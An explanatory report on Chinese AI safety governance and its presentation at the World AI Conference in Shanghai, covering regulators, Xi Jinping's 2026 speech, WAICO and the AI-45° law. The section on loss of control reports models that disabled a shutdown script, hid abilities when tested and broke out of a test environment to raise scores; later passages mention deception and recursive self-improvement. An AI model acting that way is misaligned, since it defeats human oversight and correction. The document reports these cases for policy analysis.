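# China's AI safety work and its presentation at the World AI Conference

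## AI safety in China: the words, the organisations and the conference

China has a large and growing body of work on AI safety, meaning efforts to prevent serious harm from AI systems. Ministries issue rules and guidance, state institutes and laboratories test models, companies sign pledges, and scholars publish research and meet foreign colleagues. Outsiders see most of this at the World AI Conference (WAIC), which the Chinese government holds in Shanghai every year. They disagree about how to interpret it, partly because the Chinese term translated as "AI safety" covers a good deal more than the English one, including the control of political speech.

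### Frontier models and their risks

Most of the debate concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. A single frontier model can write software, answer questions about chemistry and interpret a photograph, whereas older AI systems each did one job. CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026) counts at least seven Chinese developers that now make highly capable models of this kind. CNAS is a Washington think tank that regards Chinese AI as a threat to the United States.

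A frontier model can cause harm through misuse, malfunction or loss of control. In misuse, the model works as its makers intended, but a person uses it to do harm, for example by breaking into a computer network. The most serious form is CBRN misuse, the use of AI to help make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A malfunction causes harm that nobody intended, as when a factory robot misreads its surroundings and injures a worker. Loss of control means people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Concern about it has grown as companies turn models into agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision.

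Specialists in China and the West share much of this vocabulary. Bengio chaired the *International AI Safety Report* (2026), which surveys the science. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, nominated its advisory panel.

Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight. Their developers release the trained parameters (the numbers that determine how a model responds), so anyone can download, run and modify the model. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, points out in its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) that users can weaken or remove an open model's safeguards, and that the developer cannot repair every copy. The committee also criticises closed models, because the vendor alone designs the safeguards and outsiders can hardly audit them.

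### One word for safety and security

English speakers tend to use "safety" for accidents and "security" for attacks. Chinese has one word for both, *anquan* (安全), so translators have to choose. The official English is "cybersecurity" in TC260's name but "safety" in the title of its framework. Sometimes officials use both words. A set of industry commitments from 2025 has *anquan* once in its Chinese title and "Security and Safety" in its English one, and both titles appear in IT之家's *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025). Jeffrey Ding, who translates Chinese writing on AI, uses "safety/security" in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

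In official use, the word also covers public order and political stability. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the government-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, wrote in a commentary reported by China Daily that one of TC260's frameworks aims to protect national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity. An English reader would expect three separate documents to cover these aims.

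A Chinese text on "AI safety" may concern political content, cyber defence, severe misuse or loss of control, and readers can tell which only from the details. The clearest official example of a focus on political content is a standard for generative AI that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main internet regulator, released in March 2025. The standard lists 31 risks, according to China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and propaganda. Violations of "core socialist values" come first, including "undermining national unity and social stability". Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month.

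In the cyber defence passage of its framework, TC260 warns that defences built on fixed rules and samples of past attacks may fail because AI lets attackers automate their work and adapt it as they go. On severe misuse, the Chinese government's white paper on arms control flags the combination of AI with chemicals that have both civilian and military uses. It does not address AI's role in other CBRN or cyber misuse, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*.

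Loss of control is one of Chinese regulators' newest concerns. TC260 cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, and of others that hid their abilities once they detected a test. In some cases a model broke out of its test environment and into real outside systems to raise its score. The same page of the framework also warns of attackers who trick a model into producing illegal information, which in China includes political speech, the regulators' oldest concern.

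Chinese institutions do not give these concerns equal weight. Concordia AI found that a major state-affiliated think tank accepts loss of control as a real risk but ranks it as a medium-to-low priority because it considers it unlikely in the near term.

### Who does the work

CAC has the most direct power over the companies. Developers must file a model with it before they can lawfully launch it in China. By July 2026, 169 large models had passed this step in Shanghai alone, according to a city press conference cited in 张's *2026世界人工智能大会将至，1100余家企业届时集中亮相* (2026). TC260 writes most AI safety standards under CAC's guidance. It has published a new edition of its governance framework each year since 2024, the latest on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The framework is non-binding guidance. *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging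 AI Risks*, a Geopolitechs newsletter article on the previous edition, describes the yearly update as CAC's way to keep its influence without passing new binding laws.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. It tests models and manages the industry's voluntary safety commitments. The Shanghai AI Laboratory builds models, including the InternLM family, and evaluates other developers' models through a testing platform called OpenCompass.

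Foreign officials looking for a Chinese counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes usually meet the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). This network of existing institutions began work in February 2025 and mainly represents China abroad. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) places its centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, where three people matter most. Xue Lan, an adviser to China's cabinet, heads the Institute for AI International Governance. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, leads the Center for International Security and Strategy, which holds long-running talks with American think tanks. Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, runs the College of AI and has publicly warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity.

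Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which evaluates Chinese models and studies extreme risks. He signed the 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and he has briefed the UN Security Council on the subject.

Much of the English-language record of Chinese AI safety comes from the newsletter and yearly report of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation that takes part in the work it reports. The contents page of its *AI Safety in China* lists government policy news next to Concordia's own forum at WAIC and platform for testing frontier models. Concordia's reporting is detailed and often critical, but it calls for some caution because the organisation has a stake in foreigners taking Chinese safety work seriously.

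The developers fall roughly into two groups. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (maker of the Kimi models), Zhipu AI (also Z.ai, maker of GLM) and MiniMax are young companies that mainly build models. Alibaba (maker of the Qwen models), Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance are internet giants. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) spoke with people at the frontier companies in July 2026 and concluded, in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, that most of these companies treat safety as obeying the rules and do little independent research on it. The companies' leaders have recently begun to say more. Tsinghua CISS, Fu Ying's centre, notes that Liang Wenfeng, the chief executive of DeepSeek, and Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, have spoken publicly about safety evaluation and about artificial general intelligence, which Chinese companies tend to define as AI "smart enough to do human work".

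### The World AI Conference

WAIC began as industrial policy. In 2017 the central government published its first national plan for AI, which aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and Shanghai's leaders wanted the city to be the hub. The first conference followed in September 2018. *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (Thome, 2026) traces its growth into a venue for Chinese foreign policy. Xi Jinping, China's leader, sent a letter to the first conference, calling AI an opportunity that would also raise new questions of law, security, employment and ethics. In 2019 the main attraction was a debate between Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, and Elon Musk. By 2024 the event had a second title, the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance, and in 2026 Xi attended in person for the first time.

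Ten bodies hosted the 2026 conference, according to Yicai's *2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议* (2026). They were the foreign ministry, the state planning agency, the ministries of industry, education and science, the agency that oversees state-owned companies, the internet regulator (CAC), the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the national association for science and technology, and the Shanghai government. This mix of diplomats, industrial planners and regulators helps to explain why visitors with different interests describe the event so differently.

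The conference lasts about four days. It opens with a ceremony at which national leaders and foreign guests speak, followed by plenary sessions on broad themes. CnAISDA hosted the first plenary devoted to AI safety in 2025, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. Companies, universities and institutes also organise smaller forums on their own subjects. Private workshops and policy talks take place around these sessions because so many specialists are in the city at once. In 2026 the organisers added an academic conference chaired by Andrew Yao, which had drawn 284 papers by early July.

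WAIC is mostly a trade fair by floor space. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026) reports 1,117 companies, 4,486 exhibits and 177 purchasing delegations across more than 100,000 square metres, compared with 158 forums on subjects ranging from chips to film-making. Safety is a small part of the event, and someone who spent four days in the exhibition halls might see little of it.

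China has other large AI events. Digital Watch's *China showcases AI innovation and global cooperation at World Intelligence Expo 2026* (2026) reports that the expo, held in Tianjin, drew more than 700 exhibitors that year. The World Internet Conference has an expert committee that makes proposals on frontier AI. Abroad, governments have met at a series of AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, and all UN members held their first dedicated meeting on AI governance in Geneva in July 2026. Unlike the summits, WAIC is hosted by the same government every year, and that government decides who appears on the main stage. Beijing has also begun building a permanent intergovernmental body alongside WAIC, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with its headquarters in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement the day before the 2026 conference opened.

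### Three readings of the same work

Some observers see Chinese safety work as a serious response to severe risks. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) saw growing official concern about the abuse of open models and about loss of control. Paul Triolo, a China analyst at the Asia Society, came back from WAIC 2026 convinced that foreigners should now take China's safety community seriously.

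Others think AI safety in China is mainly about controlling information. Alex Colville of China Media Project argues that political control comes first in China's idea of safe AI. Contacts close to the regulators told Triolo's colleague Alvin Wang Graylin that "safety" in practice means security and information control.

The remaining view is that the work is mainly diplomacy. Singer and colleagues judged that the government backed CnAISDA mostly because it wanted to take part in global discussions. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* reports that some critics suspect Beijing will use AI talks as cover for complaints about American export controls.

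Graylin and Triolo went to the same conference and published their accounts side by side. Observers often disagree because they looked at different things. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed a pledge on AI safety. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment read it as a sign that developers in China and abroad agree on the need for safeguards against catastrophic risk. Colville looked instead at CAC's March 2025 standard, to which ten of the seventeen companies had contributed, and at the models themselves. He asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. DeepSeek's and Zhipu's models named none and praised the government's care for ethnic cultures. Alibaba's model suggested some, along with government-sponsored initiatives.

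Singer had evidence of what the companies intended, or at least of what they wanted others to believe they intended. A minister's speech is the same kind of evidence. A law or filing rule shows what a company has to do, but not what it would choose to do or whether anyone checks. Only a test shows how a model behaves, and only on the questions the testers ask. Colville's questions could not show whether the same three chatbots would explain how to make nerve gas.

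## Government speeches and documents at the World AI Conference

Since 2024, a top Chinese leader has opened WAIC each July with a speech, and ministries have published documents on AI around the same time. In these speeches and documents, the government gives its most formal explanation of its position on AI safety to a foreign audience. Over three conferences, the speaker changed from the premier to Xi Jinping, and the language about severe risks became more specific. The accompanying promises were mostly about training and technology for developing countries.

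### Li Qiang in 2024 and 2025

Li Qiang, the premier and China's second-ranked official, spoke at WAIC in 2024, the first person of his rank to attend. The conference also issued a Shanghai Declaration that year. Thome lists its five headings: promoting AI development, maintaining AI safety, developing a governance system, public participation and literacy, and quality of life. Two years later, Xi also put development first and safety second.

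Li spoke at the conference again in July 2025. According to the official summary, he acknowledged that the risks of AI were drawing wide attention. He said that humanity should always control AI and that countries needed to agree more on how to balance development and safety. He also called AI an international public good and promised support for the Global South, the developing countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America. Concordia AI, whose staff attended, found these messages very similar to those of 2024.

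The government never published the full text of Li's 2025 speech, and the summary covers some of these subjects in less depth than Li did. Any comparison with Xi's 2026 speech is therefore between a summary and a complete text.

Chinese ministers also met delegations from more than 30 countries and international organisations at the 2025 conference. Yin Hejun, the science minister, told them that technological monopolies and the gap between rich and poor countries were major challenges. Risk prevention was on the agenda, but the official account of the meeting gave it little emphasis.

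### Two action plans in one week

The main document of 2025 was a set of 13 proposals for international cooperation, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) gives in full. Its opening paragraph describes both the opportunities and the risks of AI as "unprecedented". Concordia AI picked out these safety provisions:

- risk assessments, with targeted countermeasures and emergency response
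- systems for testing risks, and shared platforms for safety tests that countries would mutually recognise
- a global framework for sharing information about threats
- more research on safety, transparency and interpretability (working out what happens inside a model)
- traceability systems to prevent misuse
- a compliance system and technical safety guidelines for open-source communities
- international exchanges on good safety practice

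Mutual recognition of tests is probably the most ambitious item. If two governments accept each other's results, a developer that passes a test in one country does not have to repeat it in the other. Each government would have to learn how the other measures danger and trust the people who measure it.

The plan is not binding, however. It was published under the conference's name rather than directly by the central government, and Concordia AI could not identify a government body responsible for it or a clear mechanism for implementing it.

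CNBC's *China releases AI action plan days after the U.S* (2025) treated the document as a move in a technology race, because the White House had published its own AI Action Plan three days earlier, on 23 July. The American plan, *Winning the Race*, proposed selling American chips, models and software to allies as complete packages, tightening export controls and countering Chinese influence in international bodies. The Chinese organisers, by contrast, offered cooperation to everyone and backed two planned UN bodies, a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

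The two plans had more in common on safety than their tone suggests, and both included interpretability research. But the American plan assigned tasks to agencies. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates AI models, was to test frontier models for national security risks. Federally funded research institutions were to order synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers. An outsider could check a year later whether CAISI had done its tests, but it would be hard to say who was responsible if the threat-sharing framework in the Chinese plan never appeared.

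Some of what the Chinese side announced that week has since happened. The Shanghai government's *Key global AI governance initiatives unveiled at WAIC 2025* (2025) lists a new Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, which now operates from Fudan University, and a disaster-warning system called MAZU, which Xi offered to 30 countries the following year. Both UN bodies now exist too. These diplomatic and development projects advanced faster than the technical safety proposals.

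### Xi Jinping's speech in 2026

Xi spoke at WAIC on 17 July 2026. Outsiders had seen only summaries of his fullest earlier remarks on AI, which he made in study sessions of the Politburo, the party's top 24 officials. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, makes this point in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments on the conference.

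In the four parts of his speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) says countries should keep AI open and use it for growth, make it "secure and controllable", protect the diversity of cultures, and build a global system of governance in which the UN has an important role.

The safety passage is about a hundred words long in the official English version. Xi asked countries to take seriously the "inherent and secondary risks" of AI. He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent misuse and keep AI "always under human control". In the last quarter of the passage, he opposed "overstretching the national security concept" and putting one country's security above that of others. Beijing often uses this language about American export controls on chips. Critics who expect China to raise those controls in any AI safety talks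 can cite this passage.

Xi gave no examples of inherent or secondary risks. The Chinese words are *neisheng* (内生, "arising from within") and *yansheng* (衍生, "derived"). An inherent risk would come from the model itself, for example if it pursued a goal its developers did not intend. A secondary risk would come from its use, as when fraudsters use it to imitate a voice. The chair's statement, the conference's closing document, uses similar terms in its point on AI agents, which mentions their "endogenous security capacity" and risks "derived from their application". Kristy Loke, a researcher on Chinese AI governance who wrote with Graylin and colleagues, reads Xi's words as "internal" and "external" and thinks they overlap with Western concerns about misaligned models and misuse. Arcesati is more cautious and calls the distinction one cue that Xi might be worried about flaws in model design.

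The phrase "loss of control" (失控, *shikong*) comes near the end of the speech, well after the safety passage. In the Chinese half of the bilingual text, Xi says that the faster AI advances, the more precisely governments must judge how far to regulate it, and the more promptly they must improve measures against loss of control. The translators left out this link to the pace of AI and wrote only that governments should "constantly refine" these measures.

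The English translation also changes the emphasis of a sentence about China's own record. In English, China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development", while the Chinese sentence gives development and *anquan* equal weight. A reader of the English would think Xi gave safety a higher priority than he did.

Some points in the safety passage had appeared before. Li had said that humans must always control AI, and the 2025 action plan had included emergency response. As far as the published record shows, Xi added the distinction between inherent and secondary risks, the call for early warning, and the explicit mention of loss of control. He had warned about loss of control at a Politburo session in January, but in a discussion of future technologies in general. Arcesati knows of no earlier case in which he applied the warning to AI.

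The official summary of the event from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), reproduces nearly all of the safety passage but omits the later sentence on loss of control. The omission may mean little, because the ministry cut much of the speech's ending. But if the government had published only this summary, foreigners would not know that Xi had mentioned loss of control. Li may have said something similar in 2025, but nobody outside the hall can check.

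### The documents of 2026

Three ministries led documents on separate subjects, all released on the day of Xi's speech. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, issued an Action Plan for AI Cooperation and Development with eight initiatives. LexisNexis China's *Action Plan for AI Cooperation and Development Released* (2026) lists them in order: data, computing power, open source, the use of AI in industry, training, standards, safety governance and AI for good.

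CAC and other organisations proposed an initiative on how AI agents can trust, connect to and work with one another. CADE's *China proposes global cooperation initiative for AI agents* (2026) reports that it covers common standards, infrastructure, data protection and safety measures. Agents were a popular subject throughout the conference. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America, who also wrote for DigiChina, left the smaller forums with a list of unsettled questions, such as whether agents should have legal liability and whether humanoid robots should carry an identity number from manufacture to disposal. The industry ministry helped to guide a plan on AI ethics, which CADE's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026) describes as covering cooperation on ethics, risk management and help for countries that want to govern AI better.

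The fullest official text on safety is the chair's statement, which Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) prints in full. Four of its fifteen points deal with safety. The statement is the host's account of the meeting and does not bind the more than 100 countries and international organisations that sent people to Shanghai.

Point 7 repeats Xi's list of laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response almost word for word. Point 8 warns that more capable frontier models could threaten finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport. It asks the world's leading AI companies to develop new models "with prudence", give them guardrails and deploy them safely. Point 9 calls for clear limits on what agents may decide and ways to trace what they have done. Point 10 is about terrorists and organised criminals, and proposes crisis management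 "on a global scale".

The point about frontier models is unusual because it gives companies a duty. It may have been aimed mainly at American companies. Paul Triolo, who reported on the conference with Graylin and colleagues, recalls that Anthropic's Mythos model had already intensified an American debate about how to restrict the release of the most capable systems. But the wording would also cover Moonshot AI, which released its powerful Kimi K3 model just before the conference.

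The statement is more specific than the 2025 plan about which systems are dangerous but less specific about what to do. It contains nothing on mutually recognised safety tests, sharing threat information, interpretability research, or chemical or biological weapons, and it does not set a level of risk at which a developer should stop.

The official side sees the statement's looseness as a virtue. Yao (2026) argues in *New Coordinates for Global AI Governance, Read Through a Single Statement* that the statement moves governance from general principles to specific measures, such as guardrails for large models and limits for agents. In his view, fixed rules would constrain a technology that keeps changing. Yao Xu is secretary-general of the centre launched at WAIC 2025, and Xinhua published the article. The argument explains why a government might avoid detailed rules in an international text,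 but it does not help a company work out which guardrails are sufficient.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

WAICO was the conference's most tangible result. Li had proposed "a global AI cooperation organization" in 2025, and official media announced that its headquarters would "tentatively" be in Shanghai. Ma Zhaoxu, a vice foreign minister, invited other countries to help design it. According to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*, he said it would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join.

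Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* reports that they included 10 African and 12 Asian countries, along with Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. The signatories include Indonesia, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan, but no major Western democracy.

WAICO's stated purpose is to help developing countries catch up. According to the chair's statement, it will support their capacity for "innovation, application and governance" and respect its members' sovereignty. The most detailed list of functions is in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a post-Soviet association of communications authorities, six of whose members signed. It lists the main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems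 work together and supporting open source. It includes safe and trustworthy AI among the objectives, but the main functions do not include testing models or investigating accidents.

Xi announced the new organisation together with promises to developing countries, but those promises are China's, not the organisation's. Over five years, China will offer 5,000 places in AI training courses and seminars, about 1,000 a year for the whole developing world. It will also set up AI application centres with six regional groupings, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and help 30 countries use MAZU.

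Since July, WAICO has mainly gained members. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records eight more signatures on 30 and 31 July, from Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, in a one-sentence decision that Xinhua published. Three days later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that WAICO had 38 founding members and that China was the first to ratify. In Yicai's account of the briefing, Guo was still talking about preparations and getting the organisation running, and he mentioned no projects under way.

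Observers disagree about whether WAICO will compete with the UN. It operates outside the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026) and was founded ten days after the UN's Global Dialogue met in Geneva. In a report with colleagues, Alvin Wang Graylin sets out the case for rivalry. In this account, China wants to set standards and make countries dependent on its technology before the UN agrees on anything binding, and the absence of Western democracies is deliberate. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China similarly told DigiChina that WAICO is a counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way of moving developing countries onto Chinese AI. But she notes that China's earlier attempts to found technology organisations had little success, and she wants to see a broader range of members before she considers WAICO a real force.

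António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the signing and did not treat WAICO as a rival to the UN. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that he called WAICO a "natural development" of a governance initiative that Xi proposed in 2023, and said that a handful of countries or companies cannot govern AI. Xinhua had every reason to choose his friendliest remarks, but his aims do overlap with WAICO's. Guterres wants a global fund to give poorer countries skills, data and affordable computing power, and WAICO offers much the same things. Graylin therefore thinks the sceptics are right about China's intentions and the optimists are right about the work WAICO is likely to do. He recommends that Western governments take part as observers instead of staying away.

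Yao's article provides a useful test of the two views. Yao writes that developing countries need the capacity to choose and govern AI on their own terms more than finished products. Training places could give them that capacity, depending on what the courses teach, whereas MAZU is a finished Chinese product. The planning agency's action plan may offer a clue to the balance between the two. Although the plan never names WAICO, Trivium China's *New Action Plan details China's Global South AI push* (2026) calls it "unmistakably the new body's to-do list".

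Conflict is most likely over technical standards. In the 2025 action plan, the organisers urged faster work through existing bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union and the International Organization for Standardization. WAICO will add to this system if its members take their proposals to those bodies, but will compete with it if they write separate standards and then buy systems that meet only those standards.

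Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, warns Americans against dismissing the whole effort as rhetoric. Most countries have no frontier developer, and their leaders fear exclusion more than officials in Washington do. But she doubts that China's respect for other cultures would extend to Taiwan. To avoid depending on Chinese models, Taiwan is building a language model in traditional characters, using its own government's data.

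### What specialists made of Xi's words

Triolo calls the speech "groundbreaking". At the conference, a leading AI safety researcher joked to him that Xi's comments on safety "could have been written by me". Triolo thinks Chinese officials are beginning to count loss of control over AI and its misuse for weapons as part of *anquan*.

Graylin is more sceptical. His contacts described regulators as focused on information control, so he expects proposals about loss of control to make little progress with them. He sees better prospects for joint work against criminals and terrorists who use AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks.

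Triolo concentrated on the laboratories and institutes that test models, where interest in severe risks is growing, while Graylin reported what regulators and company staff had told him. TC260's September framework addresses loss of control, which somewhat weakens Graylin's forecast. But the framework is voluntary, so his point about what companies must do still stands.

Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group considers the position of the safety passage as significant as its content. In earlier speeches by Chinese leaders, safety came near the end or in a short list with other governance topics. Xi made it his second point, and had also spoken about it at a national science conference a few days before. Lu attributes the change to China's technical progress. When Chinese models were far behind, officials could treat the dangers of the most advanced systems as a problem for other countries.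 China now has such systems, and its officials want foreign governments to trust and buy them. Lu leaves open whether the new concern is "strategic or opportunistic". It could easily be both, since a government that wants to export models also has reason to prevent accidents with them.

Arcesati has the most doubts about what Xi meant by control. *Kekong* (可控), "controllable", has been a stock word in Chinese AI policy for years. It can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She does not think the speech proves that China's leaders worry about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. She also cites an essay that *Qiushi*, the party's main theory journal, published the day before the speech. If the essay reflects the party's view, human control includes preserving human judgment and power in a society full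 of AI. This idea is broader and less technical than keeping a dangerous system from escaping.

A second *Qiushi* essay, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, published in November 2026, comes much closer to the international debate. It warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay partly answers Arcesati's doubt by showing that the party's own journal will print the argument about systems that escape control. However, a *Qiushi* essay is not policy, and the journal had printed a rather different account of human control four months earlier.

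Schaefer expects stricter regulation, probably with more testing of models' capabilities before release and tighter rules on what companies may release. She also noted that Xi again supported open source when many people doubted that Chinese companies could keep giving their best models away, since training costs are rising and more capable open models are more dangerous if misused.

Xi did not explain how to reconcile openness with control. In July Reuters and the Financial Times reported that officials were considering export restrictions on the most advanced Chinese models. Company leaders told Graylin that nobody had pressed them to stop publishing their models' parameters. He suggests that the companies had not yet heard, that officials disagreed, or that the planned restriction was narrower than reported. Arcesati adds that such a rule might have little to do with safety, because Beijing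 also worries about losing technology to foreigners.

### From the speech to the rules

A speech by China's top leader can influence decisions as well as describe policy. Sacks watched officials and academics at WAIC choose their words carefully on stage, and she explains that companies treat such language as guidance and can benefit from following it. A regulator who wants to test models for loss of control can now quote Xi in support, and so can a laboratory asking for money. The new phrases therefore matter even if Xi chose them partly for foreign listeners.

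It is unclear from the speech which officials will use it, or for what. A ministry that wants cheap open models for export can quote the first part, and a regulator can just as easily quote the second. Xi named no threshold at which a company must stop and no agency with the power to stop it. Arcesati is waiting to see whether the speech leads to more technical safety research or only to tighter control of the industry.

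## Scientists and safety forums at the World AI Conference

Scientists at WAIC tend to be more specific about AI's risks than the officials who open it. In 2026 Xi did not specify which risks he meant, but researchers had already warned there about models that improve themselves, deceive their developers or help someone make a biological weapon. Their talks are better evidence of what some Chinese experts think than of what the government will do.

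### Safety's share of the programme

Concordia AI counted 15 forums on AI safety and governance in 2024 and 16 in 2025. The 2025 conference had more than 100 smaller forums, so at most about one in six dealt with these subjects. China Daily's *AI conference points to China's large role* (2024) reports that the 2024 conference had 10 forums on global governance and international collaboration. Neither count separates safety from governance, and a forum on governance may have little to do with severe risks.

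Sixth Tone's *At World AI Forum, Four Signs China's AI Industry Is Growing Up* gives a rougher indication for 2026, when the programme had grown to 158 forums. AI applications had the most forums, followed by computing power. Sixth Tone still chose governance and safety as one of its four themes of the conference, partly because Xi had spoken about them.

Safety sessions draw small audiences. The 2026 conference had more than 400,000 visits. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua WAIC 2026 From Consensus to Action* (2026) reports just over 300 participants at the university's forum on global governance, and a closed session on frontier safety the same day drew about 70.

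*Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* (Li, 2025) reports that more than 800 companies brought over 3,000 products to the 2025 trade fair, including 40 large language models, 50 AI-powered devices and 60 robots. Its list does not include safety tools. A year later, robots filled an entire floor. Samm Sacks, writing for DigiChina, noted that the leaders gave their speeches in a separate building across the street.

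### The AI-45° law

The AI-45° law is probably the most influential idea to come out of these forums. Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, first presented it at WAIC in 2024. The name refers to a graph with a model's capability on the horizontal axis and its safety on the vertical axis. If safety rises as fast as capability, development follows a line at 45 degrees. If capability rises faster, the line flattens, and the gap widens between what a model can do and what its developers can control. At a forum Concordia AI (2024) hosted during the conference, Zhou's colleague Wang Yingchun described the target as a ratio of about 1:1.

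Zhou also suggested red and yellow lines. A red line marks a level of risk that nobody should tolerate, and a yellow line is an earlier warning threshold. For example, a developer might put the yellow line at a model that can help a trained biologist with dangerous work, and the red line at one that can guide a beginner through it.

The 45° law has a weakness as a rule for developers because capability and safety have no common unit, so the slope of the line depends on the scales chosen. A company whose new model gained ten points on a coding test and ten on a test of refusing harmful requests could claim to be on the diagonal without knowing whether the model was more dangerous than the old one. The red and yellow lines avoid this problem because each refers to a particular danger, but somebody has to decide where to set them. The laboratory and Concordia AI set them for several risks in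 a framework they published at the 2025 conference.

Following the law also requires researchers to know how to make a more capable model safer. Several speakers at Concordia's 2024 forum doubted that they did. Shao Jing, who led the large-model safety team at Zhou's laboratory, sat on a panel with Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley, and two Chinese professors. The panelists agreed that existing alignment techniques could not ensure that models were safe. Song stressed how easily attackers can break these techniques and presented methods that intervene in a model's internal workings instead. Qiao Yu, another of Zhou's colleagues, said that people still understood little about the risks of large models and needed more rigorous tests. Developers need such tests to tell whether they are on the diagonal or far below it.

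Zhou told China Daily that only 1% of investment went to AI safety, far behind the effort put into talent and computing power. The newspaper does not explain how he reached the figure or whether he meant China or the whole world. At Concordia's forum, Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu who now works at Tsinghua, proposed spending 10% of AI research and development effort on safety. Ji Weidong, a professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, supported spending a third. If Zhou's figure is about right, Zhang's proposal would increase safety's share roughly tenfold and Ji's more than thirtyfold.

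In 2025 Zhou linked the law to a scale of AI development from L1 to L5, with safety requirements that rise at each level. An L4 system, which he called an "Architect", would outperform 99% of human experts in many fields and need "evolutionary reflective capabilities" to stay safe. Zhou seems to have meant that it should examine and correct its own behaviour as it develops. He also announced SafeWork, a set of research projects meant to put the law into practice.

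### The safety plenary of 2025

The main forum and the plenary sessions are the most politically important parts of WAIC. In 2024 they covered global governance, industrial development and science. In 2025 CnAISDA, the network that acts as China's AI safety institute abroad, organised its first major public event, a three-hour plenary on development and safety.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, had called the conference an early test of how seriously China's top leaders would engage. The result at the plenary was mixed. CnAISDA received one of the most prestigious places in the programme. Huo Fupeng, who heads an innovation centre at the state planning agency, praised the 45° law and became the first official to confirm publicly that the government had supported CnAISDA's creation. But judged by the rank of its speakers, science was still the more important subject.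 A vice minister spoke at the science plenary, while the officials Concordia AI names at this one were Huo and an executive vice mayor of Shanghai.

Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, gave the most notable warning. He said that advanced AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials, a wider range of dangers than the government's white paper on arms control covers. CAICT tests models, so Yu is in a position to have them tested for these dangers. The industry's updated safety commitments, also released at the plenary, did not define the frontier risks that companies should prevent.

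Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, argued at the main forum that AI was already showing a capacity to improve itself, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. He said that once AI controlled its own training, it would develop faster and could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". Zheng added that companies and countries that rush to deploy AI for a temporary advantage would probably weaken human oversight.

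Zheng devoted only one slide to safety and governance, but he had not spoken publicly about the risks of frontier AI before. His talk is better evidence of changing opinion in China than another speech by Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who has given similar warnings around the world for years. Zheng had also briefed the Politburo on AI that April, but nobody outside the meeting knows whether he gave the party's leaders the same warning. Xi connected the pace of AI's progress with the risk of losing control in his 2026 speech, though many other people could have given him the idea.

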